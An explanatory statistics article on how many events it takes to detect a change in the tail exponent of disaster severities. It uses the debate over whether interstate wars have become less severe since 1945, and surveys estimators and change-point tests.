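# Statistical power to detect changes in the tail of catastrophe severities

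## What is a tail exponent, and what would a change in it mean?

The sizes of wars, earthquakes, floods and many other disasters have heavy-tailed distributions, in which most events are small and a few do most of the damage. The tail exponent measures how quickly events become rarer as they get larger. If it changes, the risk of a catastrophe changes too, sometimes by a lot. But large events are rare, so it can take decades to distinguish a real change from chance.

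The debate over war since 1945 shows the difficulty. There have been few very large wars since then, and none on the scale of the two World Wars. The historian John Lewis Gaddis called this a "long peace" in 1986, and the psychologist Steven Pinker later used it as evidence that violence in general has declined. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, examined 565 conflicts from the past two thousand years and could not establish a trend. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, reached a similar conclusion from two centuries of wars between states. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller attributed the lack of very large wars to luck in the Mershon Center's *What's preventing the next world war?* (2019). Other researchers, using much of the same data as Clauset, think something did change. Nygård, Hjort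 and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, estimate that the change most likely came in 1950, while Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019), in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, find changes around both 1910 and 1950. The dispute is unresolved, and Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, describe claims of a lasting trend as controversial.

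### The record of wars and the power law

Much of this argument relies on the Correlates of War data, which list 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. The median war killed 7,900 people in battle. The Second World War killed 16,634,907, about 2,100 times as many.

The meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson argued in the 1940s that war sizes follow a power law. In its simplest form, for a severity X above some threshold:

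P(X > x) = (x / threshold)^(−a)

The number a is the tail exponent, and a smaller a means a heavier tail. With a = 1, an event above the threshold has a 10% chance of exceeding ten times the threshold and a 1% chance of exceeding a hundred times the threshold. With a = 0.53, those chances are about 30% and 9%.

Real data rarely follow a power law across their whole range, so the formula needs a threshold above which the power law fits well. Clauset's fitting procedure puts it at 7,061 battle deaths, a number with no historical significance. Only the 51 wars at or above the threshold, called exceedances, carry direct information about the exponent, and the other 44 are excluded from the fit.

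Published exponents must be converted to the same form before they can be compared. Writers on war usually report alpha, the exponent of the probability density. Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* shows that integrating the density from x to infinity lowers the exponent by one, so a = alpha − 1. Specialists in extreme value statistics report the extreme value index, gamma, which is 1/a.

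| Source | What it measures | As published | Tail exponent a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clauset | Battle deaths in wars between states | alpha = 1.53 | 0.53 |
| Cirillo and Taleb | Deaths, including civilians, in conflicts of all kinds | gamma = 1.50 | 0.67 |
| Newman | Battle deaths per 10,000 people in the warring countries | alpha = 1.80 | 0.80 |

These figures differ partly because they measure different things. Someone looking for a change in the exponent therefore has to keep the definition of severity fixed, or an apparent change may only reflect a change in how severity was measured.

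### Estimating the exponent

The estimate becomes simple after taking logarithms. Define the log-excess of a war as the natural logarithm of its deaths divided by the threshold. A war exactly at the threshold scores 0, a war ten times larger scores 2.3, and the Second World War scores 7.8. A log-excess is greater than y when the severity is greater than the threshold times e^y. Putting that into the power law gives

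P(log-excess > y) = (e^y)^(−a) = e^(−ay)

The log-excess follows an exponential distribution whose rate is the tail exponent a, so its mean is 1/a. If the average log-excess is 2, the exponent should be about one half.

Maximum likelihood, which picks the value of a that makes the observed data most probable, leads to the same place. For n exceedances whose log-excesses add up to S, the log-likelihood is n ln(a) − aS. It peaks where n/a = S, which gives

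estimated a = n / S

Statisticians call this the Hill estimator. The sharpness of the peak gives its standard error, about a/√n. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) recommends this method over the older one of fitting a straight line to a histogram on logarithmic axes. When Newman drew a million random numbers from a power law with a = 1.5, the straight-line fit gave 1.26 with a stated error of only 0.02, while the Hill estimator gave 1.500.

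The war figures are easy to check by hand. In a 2018 post for the University of Oslo, the statistician Nils Lid Hjort divides the 51 wars into 37 before February 1965, with an average log-excess of 2.219, and 14 from then on, with an average of 1.077. The log-excesses add up to about 97.2. Dividing 51 by 97.2 gives a tail exponent of 0.525, which matches Clauset's 0.53 up to rounding. The standard error is 0.525/√51, or 0.07, and a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.38 to 0.67.

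Errors in single death counts have little effect on the estimated exponent here. *After the Hemoclysm*, by Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel, says that the Correlates of War data overstate battle deaths in the Iran–Iraq war by at least a factor of two. Halving that war's death count lowers the sum by 0.69 and moves the estimate from 0.525 to 0.529. Missing wars are a more serious problem. For the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, the catalogue includes only wars between powers that Britain or France recognised as states, so it lists no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913. If the missing wars tended to be larger or smaller than the listed ones, the estimated exponent for the earlier period is wrong, and its standard error does not account for this.

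The standard error also assumes a power law. Clauset tested the fit and could not distinguish the 51 wars from random draws from a power law. Hjort tried a more flexible curve and found that its extra parameter made no significant difference. These results support the power law only mildly, because other heavy-tailed shapes, such as the lognormal, can fit a sample of this size about as well. Those shapes can give quite different odds for wars larger than any on record.

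### Why quiet periods look like trends

A power law has an infinite variance when its tail exponent a is 2 or less, and an infinite mean as well when a is 1 or less. For wars, a is below 1.

Any actual list of wars has a finite average. But when the underlying mean is infinite, Newman explains, that average never settles as the list grows, because occasionally a new event is large enough to pull it upward. The size of the largest of n events typically grows in proportion to n^(1/a). For 51 wars with a = 0.53, the largest would cause around 12 million deaths, the same order of magnitude as the Second World War's toll. Doubling the number of wars would multiply the typical size of the largest by 3.7.

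No war can kill more people than are alive, so the true mean must be finite. Cirillo and Taleb build this ceiling into their model. They scale past deaths up to today's population and, for conflicts above 145,000 deaths, estimate a mean of about 37 million, compared with an average of about 18 million in the historical record. The historical average is therefore a poor guide to the true mean even with the ceiling in place, because it is too low.

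Clauset illustrates how such data look in sequence by imagining that American heights followed a power law with the same average as now. About 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Anyone walking down a line of these people in random order would pass many short ones in a row and might well conclude that Americans were getting shorter.

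The same thing happens with wars over time. In Cirillo and Taleb's data, conflicts with more than 5 million deaths come 93 years apart on average. If they arrive at random at that rate, the chance of seeing none in any given sixty years is about 52%, so a gap that long is unsurprising.

This is also why comparing average deaths per war before and after 1945 does little good. The usual tests for a difference between two averages assume a finite variance. Log-excesses do have a finite mean and variance, so a test for a changed exponent can use them instead.

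### Frequency and severity

A decline of war could mean that wars come less often or that they grow less large, and one formula keeps the two apart. Let λ be the number of exceedances per year. Then

yearly rate of events larger than M times the threshold = λ × M^(−a)

The 51 wars over 181 years give λ = 0.28 wars per year. The Second World War was about 2,356 times the threshold, so with a = 0.53 the formula gives a war at least that large about once in 220 years. Clauset's simulations give once in 161 years. Neither estimate is reliable to the nearest decade, because varying a across its confidence interval, from 0.38 to 0.67, changes the formula's result from about 70 years to about 650.

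The table compares the two kinds of change. Its last column raises a to 0.93, the value Hjort's University of Oslo post gives for wars from 1965 on.

| Wars with more than | Average gap with λ = 0.28, a = 0.53 | Average gap if λ halves | Average gap if a rises to 0.93 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,061 deaths | 3.5 years | 7 years | 3.5 years |
| 70,610 deaths | 12 years | 24 years | 30 years |
| 706,100 deaths | 41 years | 81 years | 257 years |
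| 7.06 million deaths | 138 years | 276 years | about 2,200 years |

Halving the frequency of wars halves the rate at every size. Raising the exponent leaves the number of wars above the threshold unchanged but makes them less likely to become very large. The proportional reduction is greatest for the largest wars, which people fear most. This is why the exponent in particular matters, but it also makes a change hard to detect, because few wars in any period reach those sizes.

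Counting wars above a single size cannot distinguish a change in λ from a change in a. If wars above 70,610 deaths became half as common, λ might have halved, or a might have risen by 0.30. Wars above 7 million deaths would be half as common as before if λ had halved, but only an eighth as common if a had risen. Researchers can tell the two changes apart by estimating λ from the number of exceedances and a from the log-excesses.

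People on the same side of the war debate sometimes make different claims. Spagat and colleagues use a newer database of 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011, and their main finding is that wars became much less frequent after 1950. Hjort's 1965 result concerns the severity of wars, so either finding could be right without the other.

### Testing for a change

A test starts from a null hypothesis, in this case that the exponent stayed the same throughout. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one in the data if the null hypothesis is true. By convention, researchers reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 5%. When the exponent has not changed, they will still reject the null hypothesis by chance in one of every twenty tests, and each such rejection is a false positive.

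The opposite mistake is to miss a real change. The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real change of a given size. Power depends on the size of the change and on the number of events.

Hjort's comparison shows both risks. The estimated exponent is 0.45 for the 37 earlier wars and 0.93 for the 14 later ones, with a p-value of 0.007 for the difference. The standard errors are 0.07 and 0.25, so the later estimate is very imprecise. Hjort also chose 1965 as the dividing year because the contrast was greatest there, which makes the p-value too small. The date at which a distribution changes is called a change point, and this one is uncertain. *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (Cunen and Hjort, 2020) gives 1950 as the best estimate from the battle deaths and lists 1939 and 1965 as likely candidates too, a range that includes the start of the Second World War and the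 escalation in Vietnam.

Failing to reject "no change" is weak evidence that nothing changed. Suppose the exponent rose from 0.53 to 0.70, with 37 wars before the change and 14 after it. Wars the size of the Second World War would then be almost four times rarer. But the estimate from the 14 later wars would have a standard error of 0.19, which is larger than the change itself. By a rough calculation, a test at the 5% level would detect the change only about one time in seven.

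A Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) review of Braumoeller's book *Only the Dead* makes this kind of complaint. Braumoeller failed to reject equal exponents before and after the Second World War, and the reviewer calls the case he builds on this for an unchanging distribution "weak and confused". Cirillo and Taleb are more careful when they discuss the gaps between great wars. They write that the data are not evidence for or against a structural change, and the gaps support that conclusion. Their abstract goes further than the gaps justify, saying that their results conflict with the idea of a long peace.

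Clauset concedes that the small number of large wars lowers the power of any test and that a change may have occurred, but adds that it "cannot have been a dramatic shift". Whether a shift is dramatic depends on how it is measured. A move from 0.53 to 0.70 is a small change in the exponent, but it reduces the frequency of the largest wars from one every two centuries to one every eight centuries.

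## How many events does it take to tell two exponents apart?

With 37 wars before a change and 14 after, a test would usually miss a rise in the tail exponent from 0.53 to 0.70. Detecting that rise four times out of five would take about 200 wars on each side of the change. The figure of 200 comes from a short calculation that assumes the easiest conditions: researchers know the date of the change in advance, the events are independent, and severities above the threshold follow an exact power law.

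### The test

Suppose n1 exceedances came before the date and n2 after it, with tail exponents a1 and a2. The log-excesses are exponential with rates a1 and a2, so comparing two exponents amounts to comparing two exponential means. Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, derives how such a mean varies from sample to sample. The average of n log-excesses follows a gamma distribution, which is the distribution of a sum of exponential variables. Multiplying the sum of the log-excesses by 2a gives a variable with a chi-squared distribution and 2n degrees of freedom. The ratio of two independent chi-squared variables, each divided by its degrees of freedom, has a known distribution called F. Therefore

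(mean log-excess before / mean log-excess after) ÷ (a2 / a1) follows F with 2n1 and 2n2 degrees of freedom

If the exponent did not change, a2/a1 is 1 and the observed ratio of the means should be a typical draw from that F distribution, so a ratio far out in either tail is evidence of a change.

When Hjort splits the interstate wars at 1965, the mean log-excesses of the two groups are 2.219 and 1.077, a ratio of 2.06. An F variable with 74 and 28 degrees of freedom exceeds 2.06 a little under 2% of the time. Doubling this to allow for a change in either direction gives a p-value of about 0.035. That is weaker evidence than the 0.007 in Hjort's post, which must come from a different calculation.

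The F test also accounts for a bias in small samples. Taleb shows that the estimated exponent is on average n/(n − 1) times the true one, so the estimate is on average about 8% too high with 14 events and about 3% too high with 37.

### The number of events

For planning, an approximation is good enough. The standard error of an estimated exponent is about a/√n, which is a fixed fraction, 1/√n, of the exponent itself. The logarithm of the estimate therefore has a variance of about 1/n, whatever the value of a. The two periods are independent, so their variances add:

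variance of ln(estimated exponent ratio) ≈ 1/n1 + 1/n2

Call the square root of this s. A test at the 5% level rejects "no change" when the estimated log ratio is more than 1.96s from zero. If the true exponent ratio is r, the estimates scatter around ln r with standard deviation s. For 80% of them to land beyond 1.96s, ln r has to lie another 0.84s further out, at 2.80s. Squaring both sides gives the requirement:

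1/n1 + 1/n2 = (ln r)² / 7.85

If both sides have the same number of events, each needs n = 15.7 / (ln r)². The table gives n for a fall in the exponent from 0.53. A lower exponent would make very large events more common.

| Exponent ratio r | a falls from 0.53 to | Events needed on each side (approximate) | Chance that an event exceeds 1,000 times the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.18 | 14 | 11 times as high |
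| 2 | 0.27 | 33 | 6.2 times as high |
| 1.5 | 0.35 | 96 | 3.4 times as high |
| 1.25 | 0.42 | 315 | 2.1 times as high |
| 1.1 | 0.48 | 1,730 | 1.4 times as high |

Halving a small change in the exponent roughly quadruples the number of events needed to detect it. Raising the power from 80% to 90% takes about a third more events. Researchers who decide beforehand to look only for a rise, or only for a fall, need about a fifth fewer.

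Medical statisticians plan trials with the same equation, which they call Schoenfeld's formula. Survival times are exponential when the risk of death is constant, just as log-excesses are exponential under a power law, and the ratio of the two groups' risks takes the place of r. *Empirical Comparison of Win Ratio and Joint Frailty Models* considers a heart-failure trial in which the treatment cuts the risk of death or hospitalisation by about 15%. Under the formula, 80% power requires 1,156 deaths or hospitalisations in total. Trial organisers can enrol patients until they expect to reach that number, but researchers who study wars are limited to the wars that have occurred.

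Small samples also tend to exaggerate the changes that tests do detect. With 37 and 14 events, an estimated ratio has to be at least about 1.85 to count as significant. If the true ratio is 1.32, as in the move from 0.53 to 0.70, one test in seven will detect the change, and the estimates from those tests will be far too high.

### A short baseline sets a floor

The formula requires enough events on both sides of the date. As n2 grows, 1/n2 shrinks towards zero, but 1/n1 does not change. So if the earlier record has fewer than 7.85 / (ln r)² events, which is half the number in the table, no amount of later data can make up for the shortfall.

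With 40 earlier events, detecting a ratio of 2 between the exponents with 80% power takes 28 later events. A ratio of 1.75 takes 67, and a ratio of 1.6 takes about 320. Below a ratio of about 1.56, no number of later events gives 80% power.

The interstate wars have the same problem. Even with all 51 exceedances from 1823 to 2003 as the baseline and an unlimited number of future wars to compare them with, the smallest reliably detectable ratio between the two exponents would be 1.48. The exponent would have to rise from 0.53 to at least 0.78, or fall to 0.36 or below. Reliably detecting a smaller change would require a fuller record of earlier wars.

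### Changes too small to detect can still matter

The test needs about 360 events on each side of the change to detect a fall in the exponent from 0.53 to 0.43, a ratio of 1.23. Each of those samples is seven times the number of exceedances in the whole interstate war record. Yet the fall roughly doubles the chance that an event exceeds 1,000 times the threshold, from 2.6% to 5.1%. For wars, that means more than 7 million battle deaths.

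The mismatch arises because a fall of 0.10 in the exponent multiplies the chance of exceeding M times the threshold by M^0.10, which grows with M, while the number of events needed to detect that fall depends only on the ratio of the two exponents.

The mismatch is worse for lighter tails. A fall in the exponent from 2.00 to 1.62 has the same ratio and takes the same 360 events on each side to detect, but it makes events above 1,000 times the threshold almost 14 times as common.

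A confidence interval for the ratio of the two exponents shows which changes the data can't rule out. With 40 events in each period and identical estimated exponents, the 95% interval still runs from 0.65 to 1.55. If the earlier exponent was 0.53, the later one could plausibly be anywhere from 0.34 to 0.82. The share of exceedances larger than 1,000 times the threshold could therefore have nearly quadrupled or fallen to less than a seventh of its earlier value.

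### Why not compare average severities?

Average harm is closer to what people care about than an exponent is, but heavy tails make averages unreliable, as the war data showed. In *How Much Data Do You Need?*, Taleb (2018) uses a number called kappa (κ) to measure how slowly averages settle.

Let M(n) be the expected distance between the sum of n observations and the sum's expected value. For data from a normal distribution, M(n) grows in proportion to √n. The error of the average is M(n)/n, so it shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. With heavy tails M(n) grows faster, and kappa records how much faster:

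M(n) / M(1) = n^(1/(2 − κ))

M(n) grows as √n when kappa is 0 and as fast as n when kappa is 1, in which case the average never settles. Over the first 30 observations from a power law, Taleb finds a kappa of 0.32 when a = 3, 0.65 when a = 1.5 and 0.79 when a = 1.25.

Dividing M(n) by n shows that the error of the average shrinks in proportion to n^(−(1 − κ)/(2 − κ)). For a = 3, this means that an average of about 60 observations is as precise as an average of 30 normally distributed ones. Taleb's paper gives 543 instead of 60 because it uses the shortcut n^(1/(1 − κ)), which does not follow from the definition of κ.

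The number of observations needed rises steeply as the tail exponent a falls towards 1. Taleb's book has a table for stable distributions, the family that sums of power-law variables approach when their variance is infinite. For a one-sided stable distribution, it takes 737 observations to match 30 from a normal distribution when the exponent is 1.5, and 1.88 million when it is 1.25.

Kappa requires a finite mean, so it does not exist for power laws with exponents as low as those published for war. A test on log-excesses does not require a finite mean. It needs 33 events on each side to detect a doubling of the exponent, whether from 0.5 to 1 or from 2 to 4. For a power law with exponent a above 1, the mean is the threshold times a/(a − 1). Taleb recommends estimating a first and calculating the mean from it, though the result is only as reliable as the power law's fit to the data.

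### What makes real cases harder

So far we have taken the threshold as given, but researchers usually have to choose it from the data, and the choice can change the answer a great deal. A threshold that is too low includes events that do not follow the power law, which biases the estimate, while one that is too high excludes usable events. Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, review more than 40 methods for choosing a threshold and find none entirely satisfactory. They argue that in most cases there is no correct threshold because the tail takes shape gradually.

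One comparison applied many threshold-selection methods to 3,311 summer rainfall totals from Padua. The methods based on the Hill estimator and its relatives left between 1 and 665 exceedances. The resulting Hill estimates of the extreme value index ranged from 0.20 to 0.51, equivalent to tail exponents of 5.0 and 2.0. These exponents differ by a factor of about 2.5 entirely because of the choice of method, since every method used the same rainfall data.

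A comparison of two periods should therefore use the same threshold in both, and researchers should fix it before they look at the difference. The standard error still does not include the uncertainty about where the threshold belongs. *Automated threshold selection and associated inference uncertainty for univariate extremes* (Murphy, Tawn and Varty, 2023) offers a method that includes this uncertainty in the final estimates. The uncertainty can be large in a small record. When Clauset and colleagues tested their procedure on a deliberately difficult example, it needed about 1,000 events in the tail to locate the threshold well.

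Clustered events can also carry less information than unrelated ones if their sizes are related. For example, two wars that grow out of the same crisis may both be large or both be small. Clustering in time alone does not harm a test of exponents.

Dependence between events can greatly reduce the effective sample size. In *Testing statistical laws in complex systems*, Gerlach and Altmann (2019) generated 100,000 numbers that followed a power law but depended on one another, and estimated that these were equivalent to only 245 independent ones. In a record of 59,555 earthquakes in southern California, they conservatively estimated that two earthquakes had to be 791 places apart in the sequence before their magnitudes were unrelated. That leaves the equivalent of about 75 independent events.

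The sample-size formula takes these effective numbers, not the raw counts. Wars are probably much less dependent on one another than earthquakes and their aftershocks are, but any dependence between their sizes makes the table's figures too low.

Errors in death tolls distort the comparison less when they are similar at all sizes than when they grow with the size of the event. If every toll in one period is too high by the same factor, the number of events above the threshold changes but the exponent of an exact power law does not. But suppose early chroniclers were accurate about events near the threshold and exaggerated larger ones more and more, doubling the toll of an event 1,000 times the threshold. Comparing their records with accurate later ones would show an exponent ratio of 1.10 even if the true exponent had not changed. If they exaggerated such an event tenfold, the ratio would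 be 1.33.

Missing events can have a similar effect. If the true exponent were 0.53 and historians had overlooked half of the early wars between one and two times the threshold, the remaining early wars would look larger on average, and the estimated exponent would be about 0.46. A complete later record would seem to show a rise in the exponent, and therefore a decline in the severity of war. The false ratio of the later exponent to the earlier one would be 1.15, which is in the same direction as the 2.06 in Hjort's comparison but far smaller.

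The tail may also not be a power law. Clauset and colleagues drew samples above a common threshold from a power law with a = 1.5, a lognormal and an exponential. With about 100 observations or fewer, their test on average could not rule out a power law for any of the three. Their rule of thumb is that about 50 observations are enough to estimate an exponent reliably, so a record of that size can give a fairly precise exponent even when the tail does not follow a power law.

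A power law fitted to their exponential distribution, for example, would have an exponent of about 2.6 and would give an event above the threshold a 1 in 430 chance of being more than ten times the threshold. The true chance is about 1 in 21 million. For their lognormal distribution, the fitted power law gives such an event about a 1 in 1,200 chance of being more than 1,000 times the threshold, but the true chance is about 1 in 71,000.

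When the tail is curved, a change in the size of events can also look like a change in the exponent. If every event in a power law shrinks to a tenth of its size, fewer events pass the threshold but the exponent stays the same. In this example's lognormal distribution, the same shrinkage raises the fitted exponent from 1.03 to 1.49, because the threshold now cuts the curve at a steeper point. The F test would treat this rise as a change in the exponent.

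More elaborate tests still need assumptions about the tail's shape. Chen and Zhou (2026), in *High-dimensional inference for extreme value indices*, compare many series at once, but must assume that departures from a power law fade fast enough to leave the Hill estimates almost unbiased. *Identification and Inference for Causal Effects in Extremes under General Conditions* (2026) adds a constant to each dataset before the comparison to make it look more like a power law, but the researcher then has to choose the constant as well.

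The figures in the table are therefore minimums for a simple before-and-after comparison with the dividing date fixed in advance. Searching the record for that date raises the required number of events further.

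## How do tests find a change at an unknown date?

Researchers rarely know in advance when a tail exponent might have changed. They can try every possible dividing date and keep the one where the two sides differ most, but some date will show a sizeable difference even if nothing changed. To keep false positives at 5%, they must require a larger difference than they would when testing a single date, which nearly doubles the number of events they need.

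### The largest likelihood ratio

The most direct approach repeats a before-and-after comparison at each date in turn. Take n exceedances in order of time and split them after the k-th. Let m1 be the mean log-excess before the split, m2 the mean after it and m the mean of the whole record. Allowing two exponents instead of one raises twice the log-likelihood by

LR(k) = 2 × [n ln(m) − k ln(m1) − (n − k) ln(m2)]

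This likelihood-ratio statistic is zero when the two means are equal and grows as they move apart. Suppose a record has 50 events, with a mean log-excess of 2 in the first 25 and 1 in the last 25, so that the estimated exponent doubles from 0.5 to 1. The overall mean is 1.5, and LR is 5.9. If the date of the possible change was fixed in advance, the 5% critical value is 3.84, so the test rejects the hypothesis of no change, with a p-value of about 0.015.

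When the date is unknown, researchers compute LR(k) at every candidate date and take the largest value. The date where it occurs is their estimate of the change point. Andrews (1993), *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change With Unknown Change Point*, supplied critical values for this maximum, and Andrews (2003), a correction under the same title, recalculated them from 100,000 simulations. For one parameter, the 5% critical value is 8.68 if the search covers the middle 70% of the record. The example's statistic of 5.9 falls well short of that, and its p-value rises to about 0.16. Someone who searched the same dates but kept the critical value for a known date, 3.84, would find a change in roughly a third of records that contain none.

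By the sample-size formula, a test needs about 80% more events when the date of the change is unknown. With a known date, 80% power required ln r to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors from zero. With an unknown date, the square root of the critical value 8.68, which is 2.95, replaces 1.96, so the requirement becomes 2.95 + 0.84 = 3.79 standard errors. The number of events needed is proportional to the square of this figure, which rises from 7.85 to 14.35. This slightly overstates the increase, because the statistic sometimes passes the critical value at a date close to the true one but not at the true date itself. Detecting a rise in the exponent from 0.53 to 0.70 therefore takes up to 370 wars on each side of the change instead of 200.

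### Changes near the ends of the record

A change near the beginning or end of the record leaves few events on one side. If a fraction τ of N events come before the change, the variance of the log ratio is about 1/(N × τ × (1 − τ)). The product τ(1 − τ) is 0.25 for a change halfway through the record, 0.19 a quarter of the way through and 0.09 a tenth of the way through. A change a tenth of the way through therefore takes almost three times as many events to detect as one in the middle.

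| Exponent ratio r | Total events, known date in the middle | Total events, unknown date in the middle | Total events, unknown date a quarter of the way through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66 | 120 | 160 |
| 1.5 | 192 | 350 | 465 |
| 1.25 | 630 | 1,150 | 1,540 |
| 1.1 | 3,460 | 6,320 | 8,420 |

Tests also leave out dates near the ends of the record. When only two or three events lie on one side, a single unusual event can produce a large LR by chance, so including those dates raises the critical value for all the others. In Andrews's table, the critical value rises from 8.68 to 9.11 if the test excludes only 10% of the record at each end, and to 9.71 if it excludes 5%. For the 51 interstate wars, a 15% exclusion rules out any date with fewer than eight wars on one side. If the exponent changed just before the last five wars, the test could not place the change at its true date. It could still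 reject "no change" at the nearest permitted date, but the later group would then include three wars from before the change, which would weaken the contrast.

### Cumulative sums

A second family of tests follows a running total. Add up the log-excesses in order of time, and after each event subtract the total that a constant exponent would predict, which is k/n of the final sum S. If the exponent never changed, the difference wanders around zero and returns to zero at the end. If the early events were larger, it climbs until the change and then falls back. The test takes its largest distance from zero:

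C = largest value of |(sum of the first k log-excesses) − (k/n) × S| / (m√n)

Dividing by the mean m standardizes the sum, because an exponential variable's standard deviation equals its mean. In large samples with no change, the path behaves like a Brownian bridge, a random walk that starts and ends at zero. Kim and Lee (2009), in *Test for tail index change in stationary time series*, give a 5% critical value of 1.35. In the example with 25 events on each side, the distance at the midpoint is 1.18, so this test does not reject the hypothesis of no change either.

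A cumulative-sum test uses the same critical value at every date, but for a change of a given size, its expected peak is proportional to τ(1 − τ), where τ is the fraction of the record before the change. On the likelihood-ratio scale, its threshold is about 7.3 in the middle of the record, 9.7 at the quarter mark and 14.3 at the 15% mark. The test is therefore better than the likelihood-ratio search at finding changes near the middle and much worse near the ends.

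Kim and Lee's own version keeps a running total over all observations, with those below the threshold adding nothing. The total also grows faster when exceedances become more common, so the test is sensitive to frequency as well as severity. A variant that counts exceedances and ignores their sizes did better in their simulations, which used 1,000 observations from a process whose tail exponent fell from 3 to 1. Using the 50 largest observations, the counting test detected the change 71% of the time when it came a quarter of the way through, 99% when it came in the middle and 95% when it came three quarters of the way through.

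Detection at the quarter mark dropped to 15% with only the 20 largest observations, because even if all 20 came after the change, the gap at that date would not be significant. An even spread would have put five of them before the change, so the gap would be 5/√20, or 1.12, which is below the critical value of 1.35.

### Heavier tails are easier to find than lighter ones

Other tests compare Hill estimates directly. Quintos, Fan and Phillips (2001), in *Structural Change Tests in Tail Behaviour and the Asian Crisis*, developed three such tests for stock returns in Thailand, Malaysia and Indonesia around the 1997 crisis. For each t, their recursive test estimates the exponent from the first t observations and compares it with the estimate from the full record. Their rolling test moves a window of fixed length through the data. Their sequential test compares the estimate from the data before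 a date with the estimate from the data after it.

The recursive test works only when the tail becomes heavier. A Hill estimate uses the largest observations in the sample, and when the sample includes periods with different tail exponents, most of those observations come from the period with the heavier tail. The estimate therefore shifts when the tail becomes heavier, because new extremes displace the old ones, but barely moves when the tail becomes lighter, because the old extremes stay among the largest as the sample grows. The rolling and sequential tests avoid this problem because each produces some estimates that exclude the early data.

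Betken, Giraudo and Kulik (2020), in *Change-point tests for the tail parameter*, simulated series of 1,000 observations with a change in the middle and applied a recursive test to the largest 10%. The test detected the change 85% of the time when the tail exponent fell from 2 to 1, but 22% of the time when it rose from 1 to 2. When the change came a quarter of the way through, the rates were 37% and 38% respectively, so the asymmetry also depends on the date of the change.

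This asymmetry comes from how the test selects its data. With a fixed threshold and equal numbers of exceedances before and after the change, the F test has the same power for a rise as for a fall by the same ratio. The choice of test therefore matters when looking for a decline in severity, meaning a change towards a lighter tail.

Dependence between observations can also cause false positives in these tests. Betken and colleagues simulated tests with a nominal false positive rate of 5%. When the exponent was 2, strong long-range dependence raised the actual rate from about 6% to 16%.

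The results of these tests also depend on the choice of threshold. Fan, Glynn and Pelger (2018), in *Change-Point Testing and Estimation for Risk Measures in Time Series*, note that recommendations range from the top 5% of observations to the top 20%. They propose testing expected shortfall, the average loss among the worst few per cent of cases, instead of the tail exponent. Expected shortfall responds to changes in the general size of losses, which a test of the exponent is meant to ignore. But their method requires more than a finite variance, so it does not work for tail exponents of 2 or less, and the exponent for wars is far below 2.

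### Dividing the record into segments

The tests so far look for one change. Fagan and colleagues wanted to allow any number of changes in the record of battle deaths, so they used a method called ED-PELT. It divides the record into segments and minimises

(sum of the segments' costs) + (penalty for the number of change points)

The cost measures how badly a single distribution describes the events in a segment. The ED (empirical distribution) method compares the observed shares of events below various sizes and does not assume a power law. PELT searches for the best division into segments. The best division of the first t events consists of the best division of some shorter initial stretch plus one final segment, so PELT can build up the answer step by step and drop dates that can no longer be part of it.

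Adding change points always improves the fit, so the penalty serves as a critical value. If the fit is measured by twice the negative log-likelihood, one extra change point reduces that measure by LR(k). The Akaike information criterion, a common choice, adds a penalty of 2 for each extra parameter, or 4 for a new exponent and a new date. That is less than half the critical value of 8.68, so this penalty will produce many false detections.

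Fagan and colleagues first compared the available combinations of cost function, penalty and search method on artificial data. Each of 1,000 trials had 300 events with a density exponent of 2.05 followed by 300 with 2.55 (tail exponents of 1.05 and 1.55). This should be an easy case, since by the formula above a likelihood-ratio search would detect the change about 97% of the time. Most combinations failed to report exactly one change point, and many reported more than ten. Most of the options modelled the mean or variance of the raw sizes, and a power law with these exponents has infinite variance.

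ED-PELT did best, with either of two penalties. One, called CROPS, tries a range of penalties and picks the number of change points beyond which adding more barely improves the fit. The other is a modified Bayesian information criterion, mBIC. Error was measured as the largest distance between any true or detected change point and its nearest counterpart. The median error was 15 events with CROPS and 44 with mBIC, compared with 294 for the worst method illustrated. The dates were still imprecise, with only 32% of the change points that CROPS found falling within eight events of the true one, or about three years in the war record.

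A larger set of simulations used segments of 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 events, with density exponents on either side of 1.7 or 2.3, at distances from 0 to 0.5. Longer segments gave better results. The order of the two exponents made no difference, which fits the explanation for the asymmetry in recursive tests, because every simulated event was already above the threshold. Segments of 30 events are the closest to war data. With 30 events on each side, a likelihood-ratio search would detect a move from a = 0.45 to 0.95 about half the time, and a move from 0.55 to 0.85 about one time in ten.

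Of the two penalties, CROPS was more precise overall. But when the exponent changed little or not at all, it reported many false change points, because its rule for choosing the number of change points cannot return zero. mBIC was more likely to report none. When one of several changes was much larger than the others, CROPS sometimes found only that one, while mBIC found most of the others too.

Fagan and colleagues therefore use both penalties. They accept a change point when both penalties find it, and conclude that there was no change when mBIC finds none and CROPS finds more than two. They leave anything found by only one penalty to the researcher's judgement. The rule is sensible but has no stated false positive rate, so agreement between the penalties is not equivalent to a p-value below 5%. ED-PELT also responds to any change in the distribution, so the changes it finds in war data,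 around 1910 and 1950, need not be changes in the tail exponent.

### An exponent that drifts

A tail exponent could also change gradually, and Li and Peng (2026) developed a test for this case in *Time-Varying Tails*. They estimate the extreme value index gamma, which is 1/a, separately at many points in time. At each point they take a window of surrounding observations, weight the closest ones more heavily, and set a single threshold for the window. The estimate, a local version of the Hill estimator, is the weighted sum of the log-excesses divided by the weighted number of exceedances.

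The test then squares the estimated path's deviations from its average and adds them up, giving less weight to periods when extremes cluster. Li and Peng compare this total with totals from simulated power-law data with a constant exponent. Because the simulated data go through the same procedure, the critical value already accounts for checking every date.

They measured the test's power on records of 1,000 observations with about 100 exceedances and records of 2,000 with about 150. The table converts their results to tail exponents.

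| Change in gamma | Change in tail exponent a | Detected, 1,000 observations | Detected, 2,000 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
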